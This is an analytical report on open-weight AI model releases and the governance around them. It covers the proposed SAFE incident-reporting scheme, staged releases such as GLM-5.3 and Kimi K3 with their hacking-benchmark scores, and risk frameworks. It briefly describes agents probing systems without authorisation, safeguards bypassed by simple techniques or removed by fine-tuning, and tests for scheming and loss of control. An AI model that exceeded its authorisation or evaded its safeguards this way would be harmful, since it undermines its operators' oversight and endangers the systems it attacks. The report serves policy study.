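Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes many of the tools that members have contributed. Nvidia's OpenShell limits what an agent can see and do on a computer. Amazon's Cedar is a language for writing rules about what an agent may do. Cloudflare, Capital One and Visa have each released software that uses AI to find weaknesses in code. Uber has published parts of a system that reconstructs what an agent did and why, and says the system handles more than 200,000 agent sessions a day. Hugging Face's Safetensors is a file format that lets people load weights without the risk of running hidden code.

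These tools mostly protect an organisation that runs AI from attackers, or from its own agents. They do little to stop someone who downloads a model to attack others, because that person can choose not to install them. Garak, an Nvidia program that checks models for data leaks and for prompts that defeat their safeguards, comes closer to a release test, since security teams can run it before a model ships. But the Alliance does not require anyone to use it and sets no minimum score. SpaceXAI, another member, plans to publish the weights of its Grok models, and Nvidia welcomes the plan in its announcement without mentioning any test the models must pass first.

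#### The SAFE guidelines

In its first weeks the Alliance also drafted rules for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would collect reports of security incidents involving AI, look for recurring failures, and recommend ways to prevent them. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft, and the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened it for public comment on 4 August. SAFE is modeled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which aviation workers voluntarily send confidential reports.

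Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) and Cybersecurity Dive give most of the details:

- **Participants.** AI developers, companies that deploy models, cloud and tool providers, researchers and operators of critical infrastructure could all join. Government agencies could attend as observers without control.
- **Incidents.** Members would report a case in which an AI system gets into someone else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no authorisation. They would also report certain near misses. An agent's mistaken belief that it was in a simulation would not excuse its operator from reporting.
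- **Evidence.** Members would keep the prompts, the record of the agent's steps and tool use, and details of its permissions and credentials.
- **Deadlines.** A member would warn affected organisations as soon as possible and tell customers about a credible data exposure within 72 hours. SAFE would get a confidential report within four business days. A preliminary public report would follow within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90.
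- **Analysis.** Reviewers would examine the whole system, including the model, its safeguards, the tools it used and the people who ran it. The purpose would be to learn from the incident, not to assign blame.
- **Guidance.** SAFE could publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings for others to reuse.
- **Governance.** No single company or part of the industry would control the findings, and the same process would cover open and closed systems.

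Jacob Krell, a security specialist at Suzu Labs, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that sharing near misses would be the most valuable part of the initiative. Breaches make the news, but a company has little reason to announce that its agent tried to cross a boundary and failed.

The proposal has obvious gaps. It gives companies no formal legal protection when they report something damaging, although Nvidia's deputy security chief told Axios there had been "very little pushback". OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models caused the summer's best-known incidents, do not belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance. A CircleID contributor worried about legitimacy because organisations close to the leading AI markets wrote most of the draft. The contributor added that the bodies running the internet's address system took about twenty years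 to gain broad international acceptance. The Alliance's Linux Foundation page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still presents SAFE as a request for comments.

Even if every member adopted SAFE in full, it would not bind a developer before publication, because its duties begin when something goes wrong. Those duties also depend on whoever operates the agent, because the operator has the records. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice-president, compared the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, to an aircraft's flight recorder. A criminal who runs downloaded weights chooses the harness and can switch off its records or keep them secret. SAFE could still influence later releases if its findings led to tests that developers agreed to run before publishing. The draft allows for such tests but does not make them a condition of release.

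### Who stands to gain

Many signatories would make money from wider use of open weights. The table separates what is on record about each group from motives that an observer can only infer. Some companies belong in several rows.

| Group | Examples | On record | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Nvidia, AMD, Intel | They sell processors for AI; Nvidia also publishes open-weight models | They want many customers instead of a few giant laboratories |
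| Cloud hosts | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, CoreWeave | They rent out computing power to run AI | They want more models to host and less dependence on any one developer |
| Firms that build on models | Palantir, Replit, DoorDash | They put models into their own products; Palantir is building custom open-weight models with Nvidia | They want cheaper models and more bargaining power |
| Security vendors | CrowdStrike, Cisco | CrowdStrike is fine-tuning an Nvidia model; Cisco has released small security models | They expect more AI on customers' own machines to increase demand for protection |
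| Model developers | Mistral, Meta, OpenAI, Google | Mistral and Meta have published weights; OpenAI and Google offer mostly closed models | OpenAI and Google want to remain free to publish, or to avoid seeming hostile to openness |
| Non-profit communities | Linux Foundation, Mozilla, EleutherAI | They support open technology; the Linux Foundation now hosts the Alliance | They want openness to remain the norm, and a say in its rules |
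| Investors | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | They fund start-ups | They expect cheap models to make those companies more valuable |

Palantir's interest is the best documented. On 1 July its chief executive, Alex Karp, said on CNBC that charging for AI by the token had "gone completely wrong". AI Central noted that Palantir also announced an expanded partnership with Nvidia to build custom open-weight models for American government agencies. Karp was criticising his competitors' product while selling an alternative, and a few weeks later he signed the letter.

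Truthout makes the broader criticism that the signatories call for competition in models, where most of them would benefit, but not in the markets where they are strongest. Published weights may free a customer from a particular model developer, but the customer still needs chips and usually a cloud provider. Nvidia, which leads the market for AI chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which lead in cloud computing, all signed. The request for more public spending on computing power fits this criticism, since much of that money would presumably go to the same companies.

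Commercial interest explains why the signatories chose to campaign, but it does not make their arguments wrong. A hospital that keeps patient records on its own machines gains privacy whether or not Nvidia sold it the chips. Rejecting arguments because of commercial interest would also exclude almost everyone in the industry from this debate. The same standard has to apply to the other side. AI Central observed that Amodei's proposals also suit his company's business, because chip controls and action against distillation protect its investment in training frontier models.

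A party's interest matters more when only that party holds the evidence for its claim. CrowdStrike reports that its fine-tuned model wrote investigation queries with 96 percent accuracy, but the figure comes from internal testing, and outsiders should treat it with the same caution as the start-ups' survey. Interest may also help explain why the letter does not propose a test that a model must pass before publication, since such a test would impose costs and delays on the developers who signed.

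The signatories' stated reasons also deserve some weight. Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, said it had signed because open-weight models were critical to dealing with the attack on Hugging Face. This security argument is plausible, but it is also good publicity for the company's products, and outsiders can't tell whether security or publicity mattered more to the people who decided to sign.

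### Did the lobbying work?

The administration backed away from its harshest options after the companies protested, but that sequence is weak evidence that their letters caused the retreat. Politico reported, according to Herald Business, that senior White House officials and cabinet members discussed Chinese open-weight models on the evening of Monday 20 July and did not seriously consider an outright ban. The start-ups sent their letter two days after that discussion, and the larger companies sent theirs four days after it. If Politico's anonymous sources were right, no ban was close when the companies wrote, so neither letter stopped one.

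The letters could still have affected milder options, such as sanctions or limits on what American cloud companies may host. Several signatories would have lost business under such limits, so they also had reason to complain privately. An observer with only the public letters cannot separate their effect from that of phone calls and meetings, or from the administration's wish not to anger Beijing. Better evidence would be a draft order that changed after a meeting with the companies, or an official's account of why the plan failed. The administration had also favoured American open models since its action plan of July 2025, so on that point the signatories were asking it to keep its policy.

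Later measures are just as hard to attribute. The bill that Congress advanced in September to promote American open models resembles what the coalition wanted, but politicians who distrusted Chinese AI wanted something similar. In a letter to the commerce secretary in late July, Senator Cotton's office warned that customers were moving to Chinese open-weight models as a "good enough" substitute for American ones, and argued that America should get the rest of the world to build on its models instead. The order barring DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems was not clearly a defeat for the coalition, because the start-ups had already accepted that the government could set stricter rules for its own systems.

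## How companies have staged the release of open models

The industry letter leaves each developer to decide when a model is ready to publish. Some publish the weights on the day they announce a model, while others sell access for a few weeks first. Some publish a weaker model and keep their best one closed, and others wait until a model is out of date. A delay can serve safety or revenue, and companies rarely publish enough information for outsiders to tell which.

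### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI ran the best-known early experiment in staged release with GPT-2, which it announced on 14 February 2019. The model could continue a passage of text far more fluently than its predecessors. OpenAI had trained four sizes but published only the smallest, with 124 million weights, because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* treats this decision as the start of the company's retreat from fully open releases.

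OpenAI published a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights in May 2019, one with 774 million on 20 August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November. Between releases, it watched for misuse and shared the unpublished versions with outside researchers, including groups at Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. Irene Solaiman, who later drew up the gradient of release options, led the final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

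The Cornell group asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small final increase made it more inclined to publish. This early use of marginal-risk reasoning had the weakness that Bengio and colleagues later described, because OpenAI was comparing the full model with one it had published eleven weeks earlier. The increase over the 355-million version was more than four times as large.

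The Middlebury group showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for their cause. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, but did not consider it accurate enough to rely on alone. The company also reported seeing "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This lack of evidence could mean GPT-2 was harmless, the delay had worked, or nobody could see what people were doing with their copies.

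The experiment also showed that a delay can lose its value if others replicate the model. In August 2019, two computer science graduates from Brown University published a replica of the full model, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. By the time OpenAI published the original in November, spammers could have been using the replica for more than two months.

OpenAI did not sell access to GPT-2, so it earned nothing directly by waiting. Critics accused it of calling the model dangerous to get publicity, but publicity alone would not have required nine months of outside research.

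### Weights on the first day

Thinking Machines, a start-up led by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, published the weights of its first model, Inkling, when it announced the model on 15 July 2026. Inkling has 975 billion weights and is released under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell it with few conditions. The company said that Inkling was not the strongest model available, "open or closed". This makes immediate publication easier to defend, because a more capable open-weight model was already available.

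The company has released little evidence to help outsiders judge the model's safety. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) found the model card (the developer's description of the model and its tests) much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories.

Thinking Machines also previewed Inkling-Small, which has 276 billion weights, and promised to publish them once it had finished testing. The company probably held the model back because it was unfinished rather than because of worries about misuse, since it published its larger model at once. Criminals could run the smaller model on cheaper hardware, but neither Axios nor Willison reports that the company gave this as a reason for the delay.

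Revenue does not explain the wait well either, because Thinking Machines sells fine-tuning through a service called Tinker, and each published model gives customers another model to fine-tune there. Axios thought Murati might decide case by case which later models to open.

### Paid access before publication

During the eleven days when Moonshot offered Kimi K3 only on its own platform, the UK AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested the model's hacking ability. In a preliminary assessment published on 23 July, they reported that K3 lagged behind the best models in cybersecurity (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best models reached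 it on 20 of the flaws on average.

K3 did better in a simulated attack on a company network, completing all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The two institutes took this to mean that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in their tests.

Moonshot published the weights four days later, on the date it had already announced. Outsiders had learned something important about the model before the release became permanent, but the institutes had no power to stop publication, and it did not depend on any test result. Moonshot was selling access throughout the interval, so its schedule fits a revenue motive better than a safety one, although eleven days is a short time to earn much.

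### GLM-5.3

Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China, published the weights of GLM-5.2 on launch day in June 2026. When it announced its next release, GLM-5.3, on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks for safety, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Zhipu planned to use the time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards.

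Gabriel Wagner, who studies AI governance at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, told Reuters that "to the best of my knowledge" no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. eWeek reported his remark in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

#### Where the hacking ability came from

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all the improvement came from post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a useful assistant. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu writes that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as the company expanded this training.

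Accounts differ on how much of GLM-5.3's cyber ability Zhipu intended. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* says that the company did not train GLM-5.3 as a dedicated cybersecurity model and that the ability emerged from long, varied programming tasks. Axios reports that Zhipu deliberately let the model practise cyber tasks. Both accounts could be true if, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests, Zhipu rewarded the model for finding flaws and its ability to exploit them then grew more than the company had aimed for. That is plausible, but a developer that trains a model to find flaws should expect it to get better at exploiting them too, and can schedule safety tests accordingly.

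#### The scores

Zhipu published the scores below with the announcement. CyberGym measures whether a model can find and confirm known flaws in source code. ExploitBench gives partial credit for progress towards a working exploit, so a score of 54.4 percent does not mean that more than half the exploits worked. ExploitGym counts the exploits a model completes out of 869 tasks.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
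|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 77.2% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 24.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | 130 | 39 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

The model card credits the Anthropic scores to Fable 5, while eWeek and KrASIA give the same numbers for the more restricted Mythos 5.

GLM-5.3's first place on CyberGym is uncertain because it rests on a single run and a lead of less than one percentage point. EvoLink (2026), a company that sells access to AI models, reported that Zhipu's Chinese documentation listed the score as 83.5 percent. If that figure is correct, GLM-5.3 came just behind both American models.

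The ExploitBench result is easier to believe because Zhipu's scores for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 almost exactly match the 24 and 32 percent that UK AISI / CAISI measured in July. This suggests that Zhipu ran the test properly, though it doesn't verify GLM-5.3's own score.

The "hours" in the ExploitGym comparison are not clock time. Zhipu calculated each model's time from its usual output speed, 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for K3. noze's *GLM-5.3*, a close reading of the release by an Italian technology firm, concluded that this gave the models equal token budgets, but the model card's wording suggests that it did not. At those speeds, and ignoring time spent on other steps, a two-hour limit gives GLM-5.3 about 828,000 tokens and K3 only 288,000. K3 gets a similar number only with the six-hour limit, under which it completes 70 tasks, compared with GLM-5.3's 105 in two hours. On this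 reading, GLM-5.3 still leads, but by much less than the two-hour scores of 105 and 36 suggest.

#### What happened during the delay

Zhipu sold access to GLM-5.3 while withholding the weights. Subscriptions cost between $18 and $168 a month, and developers could also pay by the token. The company reserved the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for selected partners and verified users under a "trusted access" programme. A demonstration page on Hugging Face, *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, reproduces an application form for organisations.

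Such a programme can restrict only the hosted service. Axios noted that Zhipu acknowledged in its announcement on X that it would lose control of the model once the weights were public. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with the lasting registration requirements that OpenAI and Anthropic impose on users of their most capable hacking models.

On 28 August Zhipu announced that the weights of GLM-5.3 were available. According to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), Li Zixuan, who leads Z.ai, said that the company had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's advanced cyber capabilities. noze dates the release of the weights to 25 August, so the files may have appeared on Hugging Face three days before the announcement, which would make the delay eleven days instead of fourteen.

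Outsiders know very little about that evaluation. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says that vetted security partners took part, but none of the launch coverage names them. eWeek reports that Zhipu had added safeguards to reject malicious requests while allowing legitimate security testing. Zhipu's model card explains in detail how the company measured the model's abilities, but it does not describe the safety tests, report their results or say what Zhipu changed because of them.

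The CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym scores in the model card are identical to those in the August announcement. These tests involve some randomness, so a fresh run would almost certainly have produced slightly different numbers. Zhipu therefore probably did not publish new measurements after the two weeks of work. Only Zhipu's own statements support its claims that it evaluated the model thoroughly and made it safer.

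The two-week deadline is another reason for doubt. A developer that announces a release date before seeing its test results may still intend to postpone if they are bad. But Zhipu published on time or early, and outsiders cannot tell whether any result would have changed its plans.

#### The smaller model went first

During the delay, Zhipu also confirmed that Ox Alpha, an anonymous model that had become popular on OpenRouter, was its own GLM-5.3-Flash. It published Flash's roughly 320 billion weights under the MIT licence, which is about as permissive as Apache 2.0. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes Flash's weights as already public while the larger model's had yet to be released.

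The anonymous trial let Zhipu learn from days or weeks of real use, but none of the coverage mentions a safety evaluation of Flash like the one that delayed GLM-5.3. By 2 September, Flash had 441,348 downloads, against 94,403 for the larger model, according to noze. Anthropic later gave Flash public information about two known flaws, and the model combined them into a working exploit. This took eight hours of model time, 20 minutes of a researcher's attention and $20.40 at Zhipu's prices. Delaying only the flagship can leave out a smaller model that is also dangerous and reaches more people.

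#### Outside tests came afterwards

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, almost three weeks after Zhipu announced the weights. The assessment ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for hacking ability and put it about four months behind the American frontier. Anthropic's results followed (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). In its tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but its findings broadly matched CAISI's.

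Anthropic also found that GLM-5.3 refused direct malicious requests, but that fairly simple techniques often got around its safeguards. Zhipu had some warning of this problem, because NIST had found that GLM-5.2's safeguards didn't stop it from helping to build exploits, and had warned that users who host such a model themselves can bypass its safeguards. If Zhipu spent the two weeks mainly on improving refusals, it was working on the part of the model that publication would weaken most.

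Before release, the public had better independent evidence about K3 than about GLM-5.3, even though only Zhipu had described its delay as a safety measure. Zhipu could have given CAISI or a similar body access in August and waited for its report. The K3 assessment took a week from launch to publication, so at that pace a two-week delay might have been long enough.

#### The licence

GLM-5.3's licence closely follows the MIT text but adds one condition for companies that offer the model as a service. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $10 billion over any twelve months, it must pass a Zhipu security review before commercial use. noze notes that Zhipu decides what the review covers and how to conduct it. The condition does not apply to companies that build the model into a product with specific features or that only relay requests to another host.

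The $10 billion threshold seems poorly suited to what Zhipu calls a security review, because a giant cloud company probably has better monitoring than a small host that needs no review. The condition makes more sense as leverage over the few companies large enough to take much of Zhipu's business, though it could also help Zhipu get the largest hosts to adopt safeguards.

#### Safety or revenue?

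The best evidence for a safety motive is that Zhipu changed its usual practice. The company had released GLM-5.2 openly without delay, and its founder, Tang Jie, had told staff in a memo that he wanted frontier capabilities to be "as open and widely accessible as possible". Business Standard's *Zhipu founder backs open-source AI as global security debate intensifies* reports that the memo also ruled out pursuing short-term profits from AI applications for two years. Holding back the weights after that memo was somewhat embarrassing for the company.

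Zhipu also had commercial reasons to wait. For two weeks no other host could sell GLM-5.3, and the company needed the money. A Bloomberg Intelligence analyst said Zhipu was on a "completely unsustainable commercial footing", according to eWeek. The safety explanation also drew attention to the model's hacking ability, which Zhipu was promoting that same day with a public list of more than 2,400 flaws its models had found. Zhipu's shares still fell 3.6 percent.

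Two weeks of exclusive sales would not rescue a company in that position, so safety was probably the main reason for the delay, though revenue made it easier to accept. Zhipu could still have been sincere about safety and run a weak evaluation, and it has given outsiders no way to judge how good the evaluation was.

### Mistral Large 4

The French company Mistral also offered hosted access first for its flagship Mistral Large 4. It opened a preview on 6 October 2026 and announced that the weights would follow on 27 October. The planned three-week interval was longer than Moonshot's or Zhipu's. Mistral had previously published the weights of Mistral Large 3 on launch day, in December 2025.

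A preview lets a company fix faults before they become permanent, but it also lets it sign up customers while nobody else can host the model. Mistral's schedule is consistent with either aim, so showing a safety motive would take more specific evidence, such as a test it had promised to run during the preview or a result that would have made it postpone the release.

### Keeping the flagship closed

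Other companies publish a separate model and keep their best one for paying customers. OpenAI published two models called gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence on 5 August 2025, and released its closed flagship, GPT-5, two days later. It had planned to publish the open weights in July, but on 11 July its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release to allow more safety tests and said he did not know how long they would take.

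The case for a safety motive is stronger for gpt-oss than for GLM-5.3. OpenAI earned no revenue from the model during the delay, because it did not sell access, and Altman had not set a new release date in advance. The company published the weights along with tests of versions it had deliberately trained to be dangerous, and outside experts had reviewed its methods. A commercial motive is still possible. Moonshot released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model, the day Altman announced the delay, and OpenAI may have wanted time to see how its own model compared.

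Meta took a similar approach in 2026. It introduced the closed Muse Spark in April and the open-weight Muse Glimmer on 10 August. Glimmer is a different model, and its publication did not make Spark's weights public, so this was not a staged release.

With this approach, a company would keep its most capable model closed whether it wanted to prevent misuse or charge for access. An outsider could distinguish these motives only when they would lead to different decisions, for example if the company published a valuable model that its tests had found safe, or withheld a dangerous one that earned nothing. The protection gained by keeping the flagship closed also depends on how much more capable it is than the open model. If the open model is nearly as good at hacking, keeping the flagship closed adds little protection against cyberattacks, though it still protects the company's income.

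### Opening an old model

A developer can also wait to publish a model's weights until the model no longer earns much. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, published the weights of Grok 2.5, about a year after it introduced the Grok 2 series. Musk called it "our best model last year". By then xAI was selling Grok 4, so few customers would have paid for Grok 2.5.

xAI did not present that year as a safety delay, and revenue explains it well. The licence also protected the company's position by forbidding people to use the model to train competing ones. Still, a long commercial delay can make publication safer by accident. The company has a year to see how people misuse the hosted model, and by the end of it other open-weight models have often caught up, so the release adds little.

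Experience with a hosted service is a limited safety test. The developer learns how people misuse the model with safeguards in place and under the developer's watch, but much less about what they would do after retraining it on their own machines.

### The releases compared

A dash in the table means the public evidence above is inconclusive. The second column shows the time from a model's announcement or hosted launch to the publication of its weights. For gpt-oss, it shows the length of the postponement instead.

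| Model | Interval before weights | Tests published by the time of release | Outside testers | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full size (2019) | Almost nine months, with smaller versions in between | Credibility, misuse, detection and bias | Cornell, Middlebury and other partners | Modified MIT |
| gpt-oss (2025) | About three and a half weeks, with no hosted access | Worst-case misuse tests | Outside experts reviewed the methods | Apache 2.0 |
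| Grok 2.5 (2025) | About a year | — | — | xAI's own, with a ban on training competing models |
| Inkling (2026) | None | A short model card | — | Apache 2.0 |
| Inkling-Small (2026) | Until testing ended | — | — | — |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 11 days | Government cyber tests, four days earlier | UK AISI / CAISI | Moonshot's own; larger hosts need an agreement |
| Muse Glimmer (2026) | — | — | — | — |
| GLM-5.3 (2026) | 11 to 14 days | Zhipu's own capability scores, but no safety results | Unnamed partners before release; CAISI and Anthropic afterwards | Close to MIT; the largest hosts need a security review |
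| GLM-5.3-Flash (2026) | An anonymous trial of unstated length | — | Anthropic, after release | MIT |
| Mistral Large 4 (2026) | 21 days planned | — | — | — |

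## Tests and thresholds for deciding when to publish

Moonshot and Zhipu each sold access to a model for a week or two before publishing its weights, but neither named a test result that would have made it withhold them. Several groups have tried to work out what a rule for publishing weights should contain. They broadly agree that a developer should usually decide when and through which channel to publish, and should refuse to publish only if the danger is too great, but they disagree about who should judge that danger.

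### The Concordia AI and Zhipu framework

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published by Concordia AI and Zhipu in November 2026, is the most detailed of these schemes. It adapts an earlier framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab. Many steps in the earlier framework assume that the developer controls the model and can check who its users are, filter their requests or withdraw the model. The new framework replaces the steps that stop working once the weights are public. The new framework covers only models that approach or match the frontier in an area of risk such as hacking or biology, so it would not burden the thousands of weaker models that people share.

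#### Four dimensions of risk

Tse and colleagues judge a release along four dimensions. One is the deployment environment, the setting in which people use the model, including the laws that apply and any oversight. A company that hosts a model largely controls this setting. But after a public download, one person may build the model into hospital software while another runs it on a private server that nobody supervises.

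The threat source is whoever or whatever could set off the harm. The term covers criminals, faults in the model, and mistakes by people who retrain it.

Enabling capability means the abilities that make a particular harm possible. Tse and colleagues focus mainly on bottlenecks, the abilities that most directly determine whether an attack can succeed. In hacking, for instance, many people can read a published description of a software flaw, but far fewer can turn it into a working exploit.

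Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand harm and recover from it. It is higher where companies patch their software quickly and where firms that sell synthetic DNA check what customers order.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together exceed the fourth, which is what society can absorb. The same model could therefore be too dangerous this year and acceptable next year, after defenders have prepared. None of the four dimensions has a unit, so the comparison cannot be calculated. Tse and colleagues recommend one overall judgment instead of a separate test for each dimension.

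By the same reasoning, a model could be acceptable in one country and too dangerous in another. This is a problem for the scheme because Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", but a public download is available in every country on the same day. A developer that considers only well-defended countries exposes the others, while one that considers the worst-defended country may never publish a powerful model.

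#### Why the threshold is lower for open weights

Tse and colleagues argue that a developer should treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability than a closed one. A closed model reaches the public with trained refusals, filters and monitoring in place, so its developer can reasonably assess the system as people will use it. The developer of an open-weight model has to consider what a capable attacker could make the model do by training it further. More people can also get access to an open-weight model, and nobody can cut off those who misuse it.

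Suppose, for example, that a test scores hacking ability from 0 to 100, and a company would restrict its closed model at 70. An open-weight model might score 60 as released but 70 after someone trains away its refusals. Its developer would then need to set the threshold at 60, or lower to allow for wider access and the lack of monitoring.

The developer could also train away the refusals itself and test that version. It would then measure the 70 directly and should not subtract the same ten points again, although it would still need a margin for wider access. Tse and colleagues recommend both the worst-case test and the lower threshold, but do not say how large the margin should be. They add that the threshold could rise over time if users of the open model find threats and help deal with them.

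#### Four tiers of actors

The framework sorts the people who might misuse a model into four tiers:

- Ordinary users leave the weights alone and rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools.
- Skilled developers can fine-tune or edit a model with public tools on a single machine.
- Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build agents around it.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, data, money and computing power comparable to a developer's own.

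Tse and colleagues think the way these tiers interact matters more than any one of them. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download without special skill. Elsewhere they write that the risk of misuse of the largest models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning such models takes so much hardware. These claims can both be true, but the hardware requirement offers less protection if a commercial host is willing to run the altered copy.

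The tiers rank people by their ability to modify a model, not their ability to carry out an attack. Zhang's master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), instead describes attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These distinguish a microbiologist who has never trained a model from a team of programmers who have never worked in a laboratory. The microbiologist would be in the lowest of the four tiers but might do more harm than the programmers with a biological model that someone else had altered.

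Zhang wants developers to specify what kind of attacker they are concerned about before they run their tests, much as medical researchers register their analysis plans before a trial. Otherwise, a company that found its model helped novices could decide afterwards to consider only experts.

#### Tests before release

Under the framework, the developer runs two kinds of tests before publication. In the first, it attacks its own model by fine-tuning it for harm or editing its weights, then measures what the altered version can do. Tse and colleagues call this a necessary step for an open release and want auditors to have full access to the weights. In the second, the developer compares the model with existing tools and closed models to estimate the marginal risk of publication.

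A developer should repeat the relevant tests after any material change to a model's training data, post-training, tools or release method. That rule would have covered GLM-5.3, whose hacking ability grew entirely through post-training.

The amount of testing depends on how the model compares with the best closed models. Models that outperform them need the most intensive evaluation, a third-party audit and continuous monitoring after release. Models that match them need standardised tests and shared safety guidance, and models well behind them need only a simplified evaluation.

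#### Green, yellow and red

After testing, the developer places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from copies that someone has retrained to cause harm | Publishes the weights with documentation and watches for reports of problems |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take further measures | Restricts or stages the release: hosted access while it assesses the weights, access for vetted researchers and auditors, or downloads for approved users |
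| Red | The model crosses a red line in a particular domain | Suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again |

Zhipu's own release of GLM-5.3 serves as the framework's example of a staged release.

The developer of a closed model can stay in the yellow zone indefinitely, because it can keep checking identities and filtering requests. Those measures stop working once the weights are published. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that safety training is then the only mitigation left, and that attackers can often remove it. A yellow model should therefore normally become green before anyone can download it freely. The framework does not specify what evidence would justify that change, so a developer could treat the yellow zone as a fixed waiting period and publish when it ends.

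If a developer discovers only after publishing a model that it belongs in the red zone, the framework relies on others, including the sites that distribute weights and the companies that host models.

#### The missing risk

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control, the danger that an AI system acts in ways humans can no longer correct or stop, out of their account of how open release changes the risks. They do so because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this danger worse than a closed release does, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. The red lines they take from the earlier framework do cover loss of control, so a model could still fall in the red zone because of it.

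Their reason is hard to reconcile with the rest of the framework. They stress that nobody can recall published weights, and this matters at least as much for a model that turns out to be uncontrollable as for one that helps a criminal. The developer of a closed model could try to shut it down everywhere. But outside researchers with access to the weights might find such a fault sooner. There is little evidence about which effect is larger, which is a reason to study the risk rather than leave it out.

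### Thinking Machines' "safe path"

The start-up Thinking Machines set out its policy in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* on 31 July 2026, about two weeks after it published Inkling. The policy is based on two questions: whether the model is safe, and whether the world is ready for it. At each step, the company intends to choose the most open option that the evidence supports.

#### How the company tested Inkling

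The post describes how Thinking Machines tested Inkling, which the company had released with a short model card. It ran its own tests on weapons, hacking and other misuse, and gave four outside organisations early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users. FAR.AI examined hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, so the testing covered the kind of risk that Tse and colleagues set aside.

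The company also trained versions of Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then ran its weapons and hacking tests on them. It reported that they gave no new help with these tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. It concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk. The post gives no scores for these tests, so outsiders cannot tell whether Inkling was far below the company's level of concern or just under it.

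Thinking Machines compared Inkling with other open-weight models, whereas the Concordia AI and Zhipu framework calls for comparison with existing tools and closed models. For a frontier model, the choice of baseline could decide the outcome. A model that matches the best closed system at hacking adds little beyond that system, but a great deal beyond anything people can already download. Thinking Machines' baseline is stricter in this case, because a closed model's safeguards don't restrain someone using a different model that has none.

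#### Separating dangerous knowledge from general ability

A developer could avoid much of this problem if it could build a capable model that lacked the dangerous abilities. Thinking Machines disputes the common assumption that such abilities always appear as a model becomes more intelligent. In biology, much of what an attacker needs is knowledge of particular protocols, reagents and experimental results, which a model learns from particular documents. If the developer removes those documents before training, the model may never acquire that knowledge but still work normally on everything else.

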